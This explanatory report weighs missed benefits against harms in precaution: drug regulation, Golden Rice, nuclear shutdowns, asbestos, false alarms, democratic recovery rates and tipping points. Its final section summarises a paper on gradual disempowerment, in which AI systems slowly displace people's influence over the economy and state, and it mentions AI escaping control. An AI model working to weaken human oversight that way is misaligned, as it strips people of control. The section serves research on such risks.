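On this measure, one year's new drugs were worth $51.9 million a year to consumers before the law and $9.9 million a year after it, a loss of $42 million a year. Because a drug remains useful in later years, Peltzman divided the annual loss by a discount rate of 10%, which gives a total loss of $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

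The law was also meant to save people money they would have wasted on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if the older drugs had often been useless, doctors would have found out within a few years and sales would have dropped. He compared the drugs' market shares and prices one year and four years after launch and found little change. He estimated first-year waste at only $0.4 million. After this and other adjustments, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, similar to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

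The prediction of 41 drugs a year is the weakest part of Peltzman's analysis. It comes from 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, which never came. If chemists had run out of easy discoveries, the recovery wouldn't have come under the old law either.

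Comparing the United States with Britain is a partial check, since a worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This supports Peltzman's view that the cause was specific to the United States.

By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, reports that the number of new drugs fell from 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. This drop looks steeper than Peltzman's partly because 1955–60 leaves out the low point just before the law passed. Cato also reports that the cost of developing a drug rose to an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s.

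Peltzman left the law's effects on safety to a longer study, so the "net" loss in his article leaves out any injuries that stricter testing prevented. His measure of waste is also valid only if people can tell when a drug doesn't work. A patient who recovers after taking a useless pill may credit the pill, as may the doctor, and their mistake would then keep sales steady. Peltzman tried to address this by examining the choices of hospitals and expert panels, and reported that they didn't change his conclusion.

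### How strict should a drug trial be?

Peltzman estimated the effect of a whole law, while others have asked how strong the evidence for a particular drug should be. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a working paper later published in a journal (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), looked for the error rate that would do the least total harm.

A trial's significance threshold, α, is the chance that a useless drug passes by luck, and the usual limit is 2.5%. With a fixed number of patients, a lower α means a higher β, the chance that a good drug fails. If q is the probability that the drug works, then

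expected harm = (1 − q) × α × H₁ + q × β × H₂

where H₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug and H₂ is the harm from rejecting a good one. The researchers based the relative harms on American data about the burden of each disease, and then found the α that makes the total smallest.

For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was assumed to have no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below 2.5%, so the usual rule was too lenient.

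Suppose a trial with a threshold of 2.5% has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. Raising the threshold to 27.9% with the same patients would increase that chance to nearly 99%, assuming the results follow a normal distribution. The regulator would then reject about one of every 100 effective drugs instead of 20, but it would approve about 28 of every 100 useless ones instead of two or three.

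If the drug has an even chance of working, a threshold of 2.5% is best for this trial only when approving a useless drug is nearly five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A threshold of 27.9% is best when rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. A patient with a few months to live might accept the second ratio. A man whose prostate cancer may never trouble him would have good reason to prefer a ratio like the first, since a useless drug could still have side effects.

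The FDA can therefore be too cautious about treatments for some diseases and not cautious enough about treatments for others. Arguments about whether regulators in general are too cautious can miss this, because an average over all diseases could hide large errors in both directions. The usual rule may be nearly right for some products, such as a heart failure device for which a similar calculation gave 3.2%.

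The results depend on the harms and probabilities that the researchers put in. The rule could also lower q, the probability that a drug works, because companies might submit more useless drugs if they knew that more than a quarter of them would pass.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains vitamin A, designed for places where children go blind or die because their diet has too little of it. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defended their 2014 estimate of what India lost by not growing the rice.

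Wesseler and Zilberman worked backwards from the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They treated the rice as available from early 2000. Since no country had introduced it, they reasoned that governments must have seen some cost in approval that outweighed the health benefits. They treated approval as hard to reverse and its costs as uncertain, which gives waiting an option value. In their model, Indian officials would have had to see costs of at least $199 million a year for about a decade to justify the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman took this figure as a measure of the economic power of the rice's opponents. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over the same period.

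The $199 million is an inference about what officials believed, not a measurement. If officials were slow, uninterested or waiting for breeders to finish, the delay would have been just as long without anyone believing the cost was that high.

The Scientific American opinion article *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* cited a loss of 1,424,000 life years since 2002 and held that the rice was ready except for regulatory approval. Much of the argument depends on that second claim, because approval alone would not have got the rice to consumers if breeders still had to produce varieties that yielded well enough for farmers to grow. If unfinished breeding caused half the delay and the loss was spread evenly over the years, opposition and regulation would account for about 700,000 of the life years. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because breeders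 need permission for field trials, which opponents can also slow down.

The benefit also depends on farmers choosing the rice, families eating it regularly, and other sources of vitamin A not reaching the same children first. Wesseler and Zilberman answered some of their critics and kept their conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Their estimate is good evidence that a working crop would have been very valuable, but much weaker evidence of how many of those years people lost because of the crop's opponents, which someone would need to know before holding the opponents accountable.

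### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The country's other nuclear stations then stopped operating, and power companies burned fossil fuels instead.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died during very cold weather, when heating protects health. The paper estimates that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did.

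In a research brief for Cato, Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected about 130 from radiation, though no one had yet been able to attribute any of these directly to radiation. If their results held for the whole country, deaths from higher prices would probably exceed the combined total within four years, which implies at least about 340 deaths a year across Japan.

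The journal version of the study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), kept the finding about cold weather in its summary but dropped the comparison with the accident. That was probably wise, because the comparison relied on extending the results to the rest of the country, and most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Stopping the other reactors could also only prevent a future accident, so the toll at Fukushima is the wrong measure of the shutdown's benefit.

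The price effect also depended on policy. If the government had paid poorer households' heating bills, fewer people might have died even with the same reactors closed. Nuclear closures can also kill people through dirtier air, an effect researchers studied in Germany.

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear stations soon after Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) reports that coal-fired power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. It estimates the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it due to an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

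That share comes to at least $8.4 billion, or roughly $7.6 million per death. If each death were valued at half as much, the total would fall to about $7.8 billion for the same number of deaths. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in 2022, they gave a range of €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the likelihood or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. If a major accident would cost €500 billion (an invented figure), the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to cover their cost. But experts have found accident rates hard to estimate. A 1975 American study put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per year of reactor operation.

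The German deaths also depended on what replaced nuclear power. A government that closed its coal stations first could have given up nuclear power later with far less pollution. So the estimate measures the harm from closing reactors while coal stations were available to replace them, as Germany did.

Blogs and newspapers often leave out such conditions. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said the closures had "killed thousands of people". It is fair to multiply the estimated 1,100 deaths a year by several years, but the result reads like a count of recorded deaths.

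### Asbestos and other late lessons

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, studied the opposite mistake of going ahead despite warnings. Its 2001 report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, covered hazards to workers, the public and the environment between 1896 and 2000. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* describes 14 case studies in which authorities ignored early warnings and sometimes even "loud and late" ones.

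Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and builders, shipyards and factories used it for insulation and fireproofing. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining around them. British factory inspectors were reporting harm from asbestos dust by the end of the nineteenth century, but Britain did not ban the last widely used form until 1999.

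Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, so waiting for proof of harm leads to many more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's use of a material causes 100 deaths 30 years later. By the time the first victims die, people have been using the material for 30 years, and about 3,000 deaths will follow even if the government bans it that day. If officials take ten more years to agree on a ban, the total reaches about 4,000, and people go on dying for 30 years after the ban. The screening service could withdraw bad software after a year because the damage would show by then, but the same policy of trying something and watching for harm would have failed with asbestos.

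More research wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a later chapter from the European Environment Agency, quotes the 2001 preface, which said that "the absence of political will" to reduce hazards seemed to matter even more than a lack of trustworthy information.

A two-sided analysis would also count the fires that asbestos prevented. If builders had other fireproof materials that were nearly as good, an earlier ban would have sacrificed little fire protection. If they had none, deaths in fires would have offset some of the lives saved from cancer. Asbestos did so much harm that counting these deaths probably wouldn't reverse the verdict on it, but a similar count could matter for a hazard with fewer victims and no good substitute.

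The 14 cases can't show how often early warnings are right, because the agency chose cases in which they were. Estimating that would also require counting the warnings that proved wrong. The agency did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none that it considered suitable.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency returned to this question in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). For one chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation.

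They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took high confidence to mean at least 67%. Their list of verdicts adds up like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence doesn't settle the matter | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
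| Regulators took no action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and food irradiation.

The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and American regulators required a warning label in 1977. Most scientists later came to think that it doesn't cause bladder cancer in people. Hansen and Tickner still thought the label was reasonable, since nobody could have known this in 1977. A decision can be sensible on the evidence available and still turn out badly, so the number of false alarms doesn't show how many decisions were foolish.

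In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme over a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

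One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never discussed this properly, and a few members dismissed it privately because distributing the vaccine might take too long. That delay was a real drawback of waiting, but the committee should have weighed it against the value of learning more before injecting 200 million people.

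Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria in food, is the past case closest to the missed benefits in this report. The FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and allowed no further uses until the 1980s. By then, the World Health Organization had judged the method safe for consumers. An American cost-benefit analysis estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. But many consumers didn't want irradiated food even after approval, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illness, so the benefit lost to the delay was probably smaller than the technology's full value.

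Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them shouldn't prevent justified precaution. The second conclusion is reasonable, but their evidence doesn't establish the first. They tested examples that critics of regulation had published, most of which came from a handful of works. The cases didn't come from a full list of regulations or of early warnings, so the review can show whether the critics chose good examples but not how often regulators are wrong.

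The definition also leaves out many missed benefits. Fewer parents in Britain had their children vaccinated after a small study suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, which large studies did not confirm. Since no regulator restricted the vaccine, this isn't a false alarm under the review's definition. The definition also excludes any drug that a company never developed because approval had become too expensive, since nobody would have raised an alarm about it.

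Even a real risk can be worth taking. Hansen and Tickner classed the insecticide DDT as a real risk, but critics complain that restricting it let malaria kill people whom spraying would have protected. Answering that complaint requires comparing the harm from DDT with the harm from restricting it. Hansen and Tickner asked only whether the suspected danger existed, whereas Peltzman and the nuclear researchers asked whether the precaution did more harm than good.

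Of the four accepted cases, only saccharin and food irradiation involved holding back, through limits on a product. Swine flu led to mass vaccination, and the corn disease led officials to have more maize planted. That leaves very few cases for judging the downsides of limiting a product.

Others have objected to the standard of proof. An article published by Cambridge Network complained that high confidence was Hansen and Tickner's subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their criteria so that people could try. The standard matters a great deal because so many cases are unsettled. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, 12.5% were false alarms. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless and half real, the figure would be about 31%.

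A better test would take every warning made in some past year, whether or not anybody acted on it, and track how each turned out. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) summarises a study of 100 risks in Europe and the United States that at least looked beyond alleged mistakes. The study found that neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more cautious, but it compared how strict the regulators were and did not measure how often they were right.

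### The result nobody saw

All these estimates, for and against caution, subtract something that happened from something that didn't.

| Case | What people could observe | What researchers had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | 16 new drugs a year | New drugs without the law |
| Golden Rice | Vitamin A deficiency in India | Deficiency if farmers had grown the rice |
| Japan | Prices and deaths after the shutdown | Prices and deaths with reactors running, including any new accident |
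| Germany | Electricity from coal and imports | Electricity and pollution with reactors running |
| Asbestos | Deaths from mesothelioma | Deaths, including from fire, after an earlier ban |
| Swine flu | Vaccinations and side effects | Illness without the vaccine |

The swine flu estimate is the easiest of these to check, because the virus did not appear anywhere in the world that winter, even in places without mass vaccination. The asbestos estimate is also relatively clear, because asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma and doctors can count them, though people can still argue about when governments should have acted. Britain is a helpful but imperfect comparison for the drug law. The Golden Rice estimate has the least support, because nobody could observe a country where farmers had grown it for ten years.

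A counterfactual is more believable when researchers can observe the steps that lead to the outcome. In Japan they could observe higher prices, lower energy use and more deaths in cold weather, so any error would have to be in one of those steps. The estimate for India depends on assumptions about a long series of steps, from approval to planting to eating, that had not yet happened.

### Who can see the victims?

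Parents of a baby harmed by thalidomide could learn which drug had caused the injury, but parents whose child died because a company had abandoned a promising drug would never know that the drug might have existed. Officials may therefore face families at a hearing after approving a harmful product, but they seldom meet anyone who lost out because they blocked a useful one. Critics of the FDA often use this difference to explain why the agency might be too cautious.

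The contrast doesn't always favour caution. Asbestos workers developed cancer decades after the decisions that exposed them, when the officials and managers responsible had often retired. Deaths from coal smoke are also hard to see, because doctors usually can't tell which patients would have lived with cleaner air. The 1,100 German deaths a year are therefore a statistical estimate. The same is true of deaths from coal stations that a government leaves open. Victims are easiest to see when an injury is unusual, follows quickly and has one likely cause.

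People who benefit from caution are just as hard to identify. Slides from a discussion of the agency's second report, hosted by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 against chemicals that damage the ozone layer would avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. None of the people spared can know that they were. The slides describe the benefits of such action as often long-term, widely spread and hard to calculate, and the same is true of the benefits of a new drug.

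Officials may also have reasons to ignore a hazard. Hansen and Tickner cite an argument that agencies avoid acknowledging hazards because the public would then expect action and might ask why it hadn't come sooner. This argument and the complaint that regulators are too cautious could both be true, because different products fall under different rules. New drugs and genetically modified crops stay off the market until somebody shows that they are acceptable, whereas asbestos was already on sale and stayed there until somebody proved enough harm. If officials are slow to change whatever situation they inherit, people will tend to miss out on the benefits of products awaiting approval and be injured by products already on sale.

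The nuclear shutdowns don't fit this pattern, since governments quickly closed stations that had been running for years. They acted just after a disaster watched worldwide, when the people the closures would harm were still unknown. Under the European Commission's guidance on precaution, officials should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, which would include the harm to such people. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and legal decisions and found that lawmakers had not followed the guidance consistently, though judges came closer.

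## How are slips into bad outcomes and escapes from them tracked?

Researchers who judge a past decision usually compare two results at one date, such as deaths with and without a nuclear power station. That comparison can become outdated. In 1966, Argentina's army overthrew an elected government. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that by 1974 the country had held elections again and was slightly more democratic than before the coup. Anyone listing outcomes that year would have recorded a recovery. But in 1976 the army took over again and set up the most repressive of the country's dictatorships, which ended in 1983.

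A list of end results also doesn't distinguish a good situation that lasts five years from one that lasts fifty. Analysts can account for time by tracking how often good situations turn bad (slippage) and how often bad ones turn good (escape). Tracking escapes also reveals the missed benefit when a country stays in a bad state it could have left. A harm-only analysis that starts from today would leave this out, because the country suffers no new loss.

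### A model with two states

Suppose a country is always in either a good state or a bad one. Each year in the good state it has a chance s of slipping, and each year in the bad state it has a chance m of escaping. Neither chance ever changes. Over a long period slips and escapes must balance, so if g is the share of time the country spends in the good state,

g × s = (1 − g) × m, which gives g = m / (s + m)

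With a yearly slip rate s of 0.05 and a yearly escape rate m of 0.10, the country spends two-thirds of its time in the good state. Either halving s or doubling m raises that share to four-fifths. A good spell lasts 1/s years on average and a bad spell 1/m, so halving s lengthens the average good spell from 20 years to 40, while doubling m shortens the average bad spell from 10 years to 5.

| | Average good spell | Average bad spell | Share of time in the good state | Slips per century |
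|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05, m = 0.10 | 20 years | 10 years | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| s halved | 40 years | 10 years | 0.8 | 2 |
| m doubled | 20 years | 5 years | 0.8 | 4 |

Halving the slip rate s is better if each slip itself does damage, as when people die in a coup. Doubling the escape rate m is better if the damage grows with the length of a bad spell, as when judges and journalists emigrate and their successors never learn the work.

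One measure can also change both rates. Emergency powers might help a government end a crisis sooner, which raises m, but they might also help a president stay in office after losing an election, which raises s. If they double both rates, the country still spends two-thirds of its time in the good state but slips twice as often. Similarly, the scan-reading software relieved an overworked department but eroded the skills of a healthy one.

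### States with no way out

An absorbing state is one that nobody can leave after entering it, such as extinction or a dictatorship that can never fall. Suppose that each year in the bad state brings a chance a = 0.01 of entering one. The long-run share of time in the good state is then zero whatever s and m are, because the country eventually gets stuck. A more useful measure is the number of good years it can expect before that happens. Starting from the good state, this is

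expected good years = (1/s) × (1 + m/a)

Each good spell lasts 20 years on average. In the bad state, escape is ten times as likely as absorption, so the country escapes ten times on average before it gets stuck. Including the first, that makes an average of 11 good spells, or 220 good years in total. Halving the slip rate s doubles the average spell to 40 years and the total to 440. Doubling the escape rate m raises the average number of spells to 21 and the total to 420.

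The country spends an average of 100 years in the bad state in all three cases, because every year there carries the same 1% risk. Faster escapes spread those 100 years over more visits, with more good years in between. Prevention has only a small advantage, which comes from the longer first spell in the good state. A country that starts in the bad state can expect 200 good years, and either improvement raises this to 400.

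The model leaves out disasters that could strike a country in the good state. A yearly chance of 0.001 of such a disaster would cut the 220 years to about 180. The model also treats the rates as fixed, though a regime that has lasted nine years may be harder to remove than a new one, and each coup may make the next one easier. It also leaves out differences in rates between countries and the fact that most countries are somewhere between good and bad.

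### Existential risk and existential hope

Philosophers have applied similar ideas to humanity as a whole. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defines it as a risk that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He distinguishes four classes of existential risk, using "technological maturity" for a state in which humanity has nearly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature.

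| Bostrom's class | What happens | Movement between states |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | Entry into an absorbing state |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | The move to a better state never comes |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is very bad and beyond repair | Entry into an absorbing state that looks like progress |
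| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for ever | Slippage with no escape |

Permanent stagnation counts as a missed benefit because it could happen without anyone losing anything they already had. Bostrom includes an endless cycle of collapse and recovery in this category. In the two-state model, such a world could spend two-thirds of its time in the good state, yet he would count it as an existential catastrophe because humanity never gets any further. The verdict depends on whether the analyst compares that world with its collapses or with what humanity could have become.

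In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) looked for a definition of existential catastrophe that could handle escapes. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the whole Earth until, thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. A list of end results would show extinction by volcano, although most of the loss came when the regime took hold. Bostrom's definition deals with that case but has more trouble with a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that such a regime is a catastrophe, but odd to call it one if people later escape, because the loss then wasn't permanent.

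They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, and they suggest that the origin of life was probably one.

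The two-state model can test these definitions if "value" means expected good years. With the original figures, a slip lowers expected value from 220 to 200, a loss of 9%, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. In a second case, the bad state is a world regime and the yearly chance of escape is only 0.001.

| Event | Expected good years before | Expected good years after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
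| The regime takes over | 22 | 2 | Catastrophe, with 91% lost |
| The regime removes the last chance of escape | 2 | 0 | Second catastrophe, with everything lost |
| People overthrow the regime instead | 2 | 22 | Eucatastrophe |

These are the results Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted. But the ordinary slip from 220 to 200 also removed 20 good years, as many as the regime's takeover and ten times as many as the regime's removal of the last chance of escape. A definition based on fractions describes how bad a situation has become relative to what was left, but someone deciding which event to spend money preventing should compare the number of good years lost.

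The definitions also use objective probabilities, which nobody would know in such a case. If dissidents discovered that the regime was weaker than they had thought, they would expect a much better future, but no eucatastrophe would have occurred, because the chance of escape was just as high before the discovery. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests that definitions based on humanity's potential amount to the expected-value approach on the best understanding of "potential", though she doesn't claim the argument is watertight. If she is right, Bostrom's version would need the same probabilities.

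Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that Bostrom measures outcomes against the best future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe on his definition. They preferred to speak of events because people find them easier to think about than non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen than that a catastrophe lasted billions of years. This choice of wording doesn't change the expected value or settle how much such enormous stakes should count.

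### Counting U-turns in democracy

Nobody has data on world regimes, but political scientists have counted slips and escapes among countries. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, gives each country a yearly score between 0 and 1 on its Electoral Democracy Index. Nord and colleagues used the scores to find what they call autocratization, a substantial decline in democracy, and to see which declines people soon reversed. They applied these rules:

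1. A decline begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
2. A recovery must pass the same thresholds upwards and begin no more than five years after the decline ends.
3. If the final score is within 0.10 of the original one, the episode is U-shaped. If it is at least 0.10 higher, the episode is J-shaped, and if it is at least 0.10 lower, L-shaped.

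The 2024 working paper calls all three shapes "democratic turnarounds", while the published article calls them U-turns. In Zambia, for example, the government restricted free assembly and speech from the early 2010s. Democracy kept declining under President Edgar Lungu until opponents who had organised quietly for years defeated him in the 2021 election.

Nord and colleagues found 204 finished declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, and another 40 still under way. Of the finished declines, 98 (48%) became turnarounds, in 65 countries, and 93% of the turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. The share of declines that turned around rose from 42% before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) to about 70% afterwards (32 of 46). Slides by Nord (2025) give a later count of 102 turnarounds among 198 declines up to 2023, or 52%. The number of declines is smaller although the period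 is longer, probably because V-Dem revises its scores.

The 70% share is probably too high. A decline counts as finished as soon as the score rises by 0.03 in a year, but without such a rise, it counts only after five years with little change. Recent turnarounds therefore enter the figures sooner than recent failures. If none of the 40 unfinished declines ended in a turnaround, the share since the mid-1990s would be about 37%.

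A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem covers only countries that were democracies when their decline began. About 80% of them stopped being democracies, and roughly half of those recovered soon afterwards. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) reports much less encouraging results for democratic backsliding, the piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments. It found that only four of the 25 countries affected since 1990 had reversed the erosion.

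The difference comes largely from what each study counts. Soldiers who seize power and call an election two years later can produce a U-turn in V-Dem's data, but a coup isn't backsliding as Somer and McCoy define it. The lower figure is more relevant to someone worried about an elected leader who gradually takes over the courts, since such a leader may be harder to remove than a general who promised to leave.

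### Do escapes get harder, and do they last?

V-Dem reports that where democracy recovered, on average the decline stopped within four years of its start and reversed within six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. By contrast, if countries escaped the bad state at a constant rate of 0.10 a year, about 35% would still be in it after ten years, and a tenth of those would escape in the following year.

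V-Dem concludes that acting early is critical, since autocrats use the time to entrench themselves. But the escape rate could also fall without anyone becoming more entrenched. Suppose half the countries have a 30% chance of escaping each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The average escape rate falls from 16% to about 3% after ten years, because nearly all the countries that could escape easily have done so. In that case, foreign donors who always arrive early would mostly be helping countries that would have recovered anyway. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare similar countries that received help at different times.

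Dictatorships more than ten years old can still give way to democracy, as Chile's did in 1990 after some 17 years under Augusto Pinochet. Under V-Dem's rules, such a recovery is a separate event because it began more than five years after the decline ended. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 isn't counted as a U-turn either, because the gap was six years. Nord and colleagues counted 410 episodes of democratization since 1900 and only 98 turnarounds, so most movements towards democracy didn't closely follow a decline. Estimating m from U-turns alone would therefore give too low a value.

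Many escapes don't last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) checked whether countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 kept their new democracy score for five years, allowing a fall of up to 0.05. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The article puts the failure rate at nearly 90%. Its counts are inconsistent, since it lists 21 cases, calculates the percentage from 19, and says that five were too recent to judge, which would leave 16, but the rate is very high on any of these totals.

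If two of 16 recoveries lasted five years, the yearly slippage rate was about 34%. V-Dem reports that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, which would mean a rate of about 2% a year if all democracies were equally at risk throughout. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since a fall of 0.06 fails the durability test but is too small to count as a decline in V-Dem's data. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a country that has just recovered is in much more danger than an ordinary democracy.

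Bianchi and colleagues offer three explanations. Officials and judges appointed by the old government stay in office and block reforms, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. New leaders come to like the powers they inherited, and Zambia's government has become less tolerant of opponents since its celebrated 2021 election. Foreign governments also spend less on supporting democracy than they used to.

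They suspect that each authoritarian episode makes the next recovery less likely. That is plausible but unproven, and Argentina doesn't fit it well. Its three U-turns between 1950 and 1974 ended at scores of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.57, each higher than the last. Countries that slip repeatedly may also have had weak institutions from the start, which would explain both the repeated episodes and the lower chance of recovery.

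Researchers also track failed escapes. V-Dem (2025) distinguishes "bell-turns", in which a country becomes more democratic and then loses the gains, from other declines. A country that has lost a recent improvement may need different help from one whose long-established democracy is failing.

### Tipping points in both directions

Averages over many countries hide sudden changes in the rates. Past a tipping point, a change reinforces itself and a system moves quickly into another state. *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) covers harmful and beneficial tipping points together. In *Positive Tipping Points*, Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025) explain that a beneficial tipping point occurs when reinforcing feedbacks overwhelm balancing feedbacks and drive change towards a more sustainable state.

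Solar power shows how this works. Suppose 100 new installations lower the price enough to bring in 100 × r more, and those bring in 100 × r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

100 / (1 − r)

This comes to 200 installations when r = 0.5, 250 when r = 0.6 and 1,000 when r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of grid connections. A subsidy that raises r by 0.1 therefore adds far more installations when r is already near 1 than in a weak market. Germany's guaranteed price for solar electricity was valuable because the market it created was large enough to keep lowering costs.

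On the harmful side, warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of global warming, according to Global Tipping Points, the report's website. Nearly a billion people and a quarter of all marine life depend on these reefs. Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), summarising the 160-author report, says that extensive reefs will disappear unless people reverse global warming, though small refuges may survive. The extinction of a coral species is an absorbing state, but a dying reef isn't quite in one, because cooler water and surviving corals could allow some recovery.

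The report counts solar and wind power on the beneficial side, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) adds the adoption of electric vehicles. Simply tallying these against the reefs would be a mistake, because reef loss is itself a harm, whereas cheap solar panels benefit the climate only to the extent that they replace burning fuel. Even if the panels eventually stop the warming, they could arrive too late for the reefs.

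Scientists can't estimate yearly rates for these changes, as V-Dem's researchers could for countries, because there is only one global climate to observe. Instead, they have to study the feedbacks, such as how corals respond to hotter water, and estimate where the threshold is. These estimates can be wrong by enough to matter, so a government that plans to stop just short of a threshold is taking a risk even if its plan is safe according to the best estimate.

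### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slip in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Most discussions of AI disasters instead involve a sudden event, such as an attack or a system that escapes control.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that social systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence a source of implicit alignment, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

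If AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply, the dependence weakens, even if nobody plans it. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Workers who expect a machine to replace them also have less reason to train, which makes the replacement more likely.

Oil states provide a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Paying citizens from those taxes is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but it would make people dependent on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it protects people's income by putting more strain on democracy.

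Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people may be richer than now, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An analyst who compared only income and safety with today's levels would see only gains in the relative form. But people would still have missed an enormous benefit compared with what they could have done with the same technology while staying in charge.

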